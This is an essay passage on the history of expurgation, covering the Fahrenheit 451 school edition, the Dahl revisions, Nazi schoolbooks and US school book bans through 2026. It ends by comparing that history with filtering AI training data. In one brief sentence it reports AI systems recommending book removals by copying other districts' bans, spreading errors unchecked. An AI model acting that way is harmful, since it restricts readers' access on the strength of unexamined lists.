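Ending the list also could not repair every text. According to Jewish Currents' *June 14*, many errors in standard editions of Hebrew books come from Church censorship. Cuts can survive after the authorities lift a ban, because later printers may work from the expurgated copy. Developers who reuse C4 inherit its gaps in the same way.

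### A school edition that replaced the novel

Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) is set in a future America where firemen burn books. In January 1967 its publisher, Ballantine, issued a version for high schools, hoping that more school boards would adopt it. Barrett (2011), in a study also titled *Fahrenheit 451*, traced that version's history by comparing the novel's many printings. Ballantine told Bradbury about the school series, but its editors changed the text without involving him or telling readers. They altered about 100 words and phrases in the roughly 50,000-word novel.

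Most of the changes removed mild swearing, such as "damn shame" and "for God's sake". The editors were inconsistent. They cut "to hell with it" but kept "your sex and heroin" in the same sentence, and removed the word "drunk" on one page but not on the next. When a fire chief talks about the masses "with their navels to be kept clean", they changed "navels" to "ears", which spoiled the joke. Barrett argues that the cuts also weaken the plot, because the hero's swearing shows his growing anger.

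For several years Ballantine sold both versions, and the school edition had ten printings. Then someone at the company used the school text for the ordinary paperback, apparently by accident. Barrett found that every copy printed in the United States from April 1976 to November 1977 was expurgated. Reason's *Fahrenheit 451 Was Once Sanitized for Public Schools* (2022) gives the period as 1973 to 1979, but Barrett's dates are more reliable because Barrett examined the printings.

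Nobody at Ballantine seems to have noticed. Students and teachers at two high schools eventually compared their classroom copies with older ones and asked Bradbury about the differences. He responded with an angry afterword, which the Cato Institute's *Censoring Ray Bradbury* says he wrote for the 1979 edition. In the part that *Bradbury and censorship* (2007) reproduces, he says that editors "fearful of contaminating the young" had censored "some 75 separate sections". Ballantine restored the text and has printed the afterword in later editions.

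The afterword did not stop others from doing the same by hand. In 1992, parents at a school in Irvine, California, found words blacked out in their children's copies. Students told The Seattle Times that their teacher had asked an earlier class to cross out the swearing (*Damn! Eighth-Graders Get Burning Example Of Censorship*, 1992). The school stopped the practice after the complaint, and the district superintendent admitted the irony was "huge".

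Ballantine's mistake was easy to correct once somebody found it, because thousands of complete copies were still in homes and libraries and the author was alive to object. But the changes affected only about one word in 500, so a reader with a single copy had almost no chance of spotting them.

### Two versions of Roald Dahl

In February 2023 *The Daily Telegraph* reported hundreds of changes in Puffin's latest editions of Roald Dahl's children's books. Puffin and the company that manages Dahl's work had consulted Inclusive Minds, an organisation whose advisers comment on how books portray people. The changes were of several kinds:

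- In *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, the greedy Augustus Gloop became "enormous" instead of "fat".
- The Oompa-Loompas, who work in the factory, became "small people" instead of "small men".
- The heroine of *Matilda* now read Jane Austen and John Steinbeck instead of Joseph Conrad and Rudyard Kipling.
- *The Witches*, in which witches wear wigs to hide their bald heads, gained a sentence saying that women may wear wigs for other reasons.

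Puffin was therefore replacing and adding text as well as cutting it. The novelist Salman Rushdie called the result "absurd censorship", and the British prime minister also objected. Suzanne Nossel, who led the free-speech organisation PEN America, warned supporters of the edits to consider what people with different values might do with the same power. Puffin soon said it would reissue the older text of seventeen titles as a "Classic Collection". The Christian Science Monitor's *From fig leaves to ‘French Connection,’ the impulse to sanitize culture* reports that the publisher kept both versions on sale.

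King points out that publishers had been revising other popular authors for several years without news coverage. Dahl's readers got the old text back because a team of reporters compared the editions.

The text that Puffin restored had itself been revised. In the 1964 first edition of *Charlie*, the Oompa-Loompas were African pygmies whom the factory's owner had shipped to England in crates. After critics called this racist, Dahl rewrote them for a 1973 edition, and hardly anyone now asks for the earlier version. His revision changed the story more than most of Puffin's did, but he made it himself.

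Disney kept the stereotypes in films such as *Dumbo* and *Peter Pan*, but began the films on its streaming service with a notice that the stereotypes "were wrong then and are wrong now". In February 2025 it replaced this with a shorter notice, which says only that a film may contain stereotypes, and stopped playing a notice before the films. Notices keep the full work available, but even Disney's first one didn't explain why the stereotypes were wrong, whereas McGuire's students read reasons for rejecting an objection.

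### Removals that most people still accept

After occupying Germany in 1945, the Allies withdrew Nazi schoolbooks before they let the schools reopen. They replaced these books with reprints from the Weimar Republic, the democracy that the Nazis had destroyed in 1933. In a notice printed in these emergency editions, the Allies openly warned that the replacements were not entirely suitable and would be used only until Germans had written better ones.

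Few people have ever wanted those Nazi books back in classrooms. The Allies met more opposition in May 1946, when they ordered libraries, bookshops and publishers to hand over all Nazi and militarist works for destruction. American critics compared this to the Nazis' own book burnings, and in August the Allies amended the order so that some copies could be kept for research. Historians can still study Nazi schoolbooks today, for instance at the Georg Eckert Institute in Braunschweig.

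Wide support for this removal does not prove that it changed the pupils. Voigtländer and Voth found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still unusually antisemitic half a century later. People defend the removal mainly because the books taught hateful falsehoods to children who had to read them, and that argument doesn't depend on how well the removal worked.

The retitling of Agatha Christie's best-selling mystery was accepted in the same way, on a smaller scale. Its British title in 1939 included a racial slur, taken from the song on which the plot is based. Her American publisher called it *And Then There Were None* from 1940, while British editions kept the slur until 1985. The French publisher replaced its version of the title in 2020, along with the slur in the text. Some people have complained, especially in France, but there has been no serious campaign to bring the old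 title back.

It is tempting to say that these removals lasted because they were right and the others failed because they were wrong. That may be true, but it would not have helped an editor at the time, since Bowdler's admirers were confident that they were right too. Some more practical differences are visible in advance:

| Removal | Announced? | Complete text still easy to get? | Later judgement |
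|---|---|---|---|
| *Family Shakespeare* | Yes | Yes | Praise, then contempt |
| *Fahrenheit 451* | No | Only in older copies by 1976 | Reversed |
| Dahl, 2022 | Only in small print | In older copies | Both versions on sale |
| Nazi schoolbooks | Yes | For researchers | Still accepted |
| Christie's title | The new title was visible | The plot was unaffected | Still accepted |

The removals that were later accepted had been made openly and left readers or scholars with what they needed. But Bowdler also made his cuts openly, and complete editions of Shakespeare were always on sale, so these conditions were not enough to protect an editor's reputation.

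Later readers have also accepted the removal of insults to real groups of people more readily than the removal of sex or swearing. This pattern is not dependable, since many people thought that changing "fat" went too far. The examples are also a biased sample, because people can only judge the removals they know about. If no one had compared copies of *Fahrenheit 451*, it would not be in the table.

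### American school libraries today

American schools are now removing books faster than at any time since PEN America began counting in 2021. The 2025–26 school year saw 11,982 bans affecting 7,370 works, according to an Associated Press report republished by *PEN America* (Buchanan, 2026). More than 4,500 of these works were new to the list, including *Jane Eyre*. Texas accounted for over 8,000 bans, according to Texas Public Radio's *PEN America reports record school book bans* (2026).

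The American Library Association's total is less than half as large, mainly because the association defines a ban more narrowly. The table compares the definitions in PEN America's *The Normalization of Book Banning* (2025) and the American Library Association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026).

| | PEN America | American Library Association |
|---|---|---|
| Period | School year 2025–26 | Calendar year 2025 |
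| Libraries | Public schools, including classrooms | School, public and academic libraries |
| Bans | 11,982 | 5,668 |
| Includes books off the shelf during a review? | Yes | No |
| Includes age limits and parental permission? | Yes | No, but it lists 920 such cases separately |

Both organisations rely on news stories and reports from the public or librarians, so they miss removals that nobody reports. PEN America counts a ban only in the year it begins, so the fall in its total from 10,046 in 2023–24 to 6,870 in 2024–25 does not mean that thousands of books returned to the shelves.

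Many of these removals were precautions. PEN America linked 2,520 of the bans in 2024–25 to state laws that were in force or under discussion, but only 3% of them followed a law that required the book's removal. In the other cases, school officials were afraid of breaking a law that did not call for removing the book or had not yet passed. The Californian librarians whom Fiske interviewed in the 1950s had been similarly cautious.

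Some administrators have started asking AI systems which books to remove. Common Dreams complains that in several cases the AI recommended removing books that other districts had banned, creating a "snowball effect". A mistake in one district's list could spread to many others without anyone reading the book, as Shutterstock's word list spread through C4.

American courts disagree about whether readers can challenge a removal. The main recent rulings are these:

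- **Texas, May 2025.** A federal appeals court ruled against residents of Llano County who had sued over books removed from their public library. It held that the right to receive information does not let readers challenge a library's choice of books. Jensen (2026), in *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.
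- **Florida, August 2025.** Judge Carlos Mendoza ruled for a group of publishers and authors who had sued the state, and found that none of the 23 books at issue was obscene. Florida appealed in December and relied heavily on the Llano ruling, according to Jensen (2025), in *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now*.
- **Florida, October 2026.** The federal appeals court for the region ruled that lawyers can question school board members under oath about why they removed library books. Waagmeester (2026), in *School board members can be deposed for removing library books*, gives the court's reason, which was that the members had acted as administrators and not as lawmakers.
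- **Maryland, October 2026.** A county judge sided with the state school board and kept Mike Curato's graphic novel *Flamer* in Harford County's school libraries, as Griffith (2026) reports in *Judge rules Harford County schools must keep ‘Flamer’ on library shelves*.

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court required a Maryland district to let parents with religious objections withdraw their children from lessons using certain picture books. Other pupils can still use the books, although PEN America expects many schools to drop them to avoid the trouble.

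The Florida ruling on testimony lets people who object to a book's removal ask the people responsible for their reasons, which authors on the Roman Index could never do. The ruling doesn't return any books to the shelves.

### Correcting a book and correcting a model

The *Mencius*, *Fahrenheit 451* and Dahl's books were easy to restore because complete copies had survived. Readers could compare two texts to find what was missing, and they knew which emperor or publisher to blame. Even so, correction wasn't guaranteed. The *Mencius* was restored only when a new emperor took over, and Dahl's original text came back only because the public was angry.

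AI developers could meet the first condition fairly cheaply. Suppose a filter removes 9% of a corpus of six trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, the removed text takes up

0.09 × 6 trillion × 4 bytes ≈ 2.2 trillion bytes,

which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A developer could keep it, along with a record of which rule had caught each page. Much web text survives anyway in the archives of Common Crawl, which is how Dodge and colleagues were able to rebuild C4 without its word list. Outsiders can do this only if the developer says which pages it started from and publishes the rule. They cannot do it for text that a company has licensed privately.

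Putting the text back into the model is the expensive part. Training takes roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

arithmetic operations. For each of Tice and colleagues' models, this comes to 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²², at a cost of some $35,000. The largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 22,000 times as many. At the same price per operation, repeating it would cost about $770 million. No developer is likely to spend that much to restore some wrongly removed pages.

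Training the finished model further on only the missing 9% would cost about 9% as much, or roughly $70 million for the largest model and $3,000 for a small one. The result would not be the same as if the model had been trained on those pages from the start, and experiments disagree about how well text added late in training can change a model's values. The developer would probably also have to repeat some of the post-training. Anyone with enough money can try this if the model's parameters are public, but otherwise only the developer can.

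Bad filtering is easier to correct in models than in books because developers replace models often. Restoring text before the next training run costs almost nothing extra, since the run will happen anyway. A bad filter could disappear within a year or so if somebody reviews it. But nobody may do so, as happened with a word list from 2012 that developers were still using years later.

Omissions are also harder to notice in a model than in a book. A school class could compare an expurgated copy of *Fahrenheit 451* with an unexpurgated one, but most commercial models have no unfiltered version to compare them with. The table lists ways a developer could make up for this, with rough costs.

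| What helped with books | What a developer could do | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A surviving full text | Keep the removed pages and let auditors search them | Cheap storage, but some pages are private, under copyright or dangerous |
| A published list | Publish the rule, the threshold and the share of text removed | Little money, though a list of weapons terms may have to stay secret |
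| Two versions to compare | Train two small models, with and without the removed text | About $70,000 for a pair the size of Tice and colleagues' models |
| A named editor | Name the person who approved each filter | Little money, but that person may face pressure or abuse |
| A way to complain | Let website owners check whether a filter removed their pages, and ask for a review | Staff time, and spammers will also ask |

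Comparing the two small models could show that a filter had made a model worse at discussing some subject, but it could miss an effect that appears only in much larger models. A developer might also hesitate to publish the unfiltered model if the filter was meant to remove something harmful.

Publishing the rule and naming a responsible person would be the easiest improvements, and some open developers already do both. A developer could also give every filter an expiry date and renew it only after someone has read a new sample of the removed pages and approved the filter again. Books on the Roman Index, by contrast, stayed there until somebody made the effort to remove them, in some cases for centuries.
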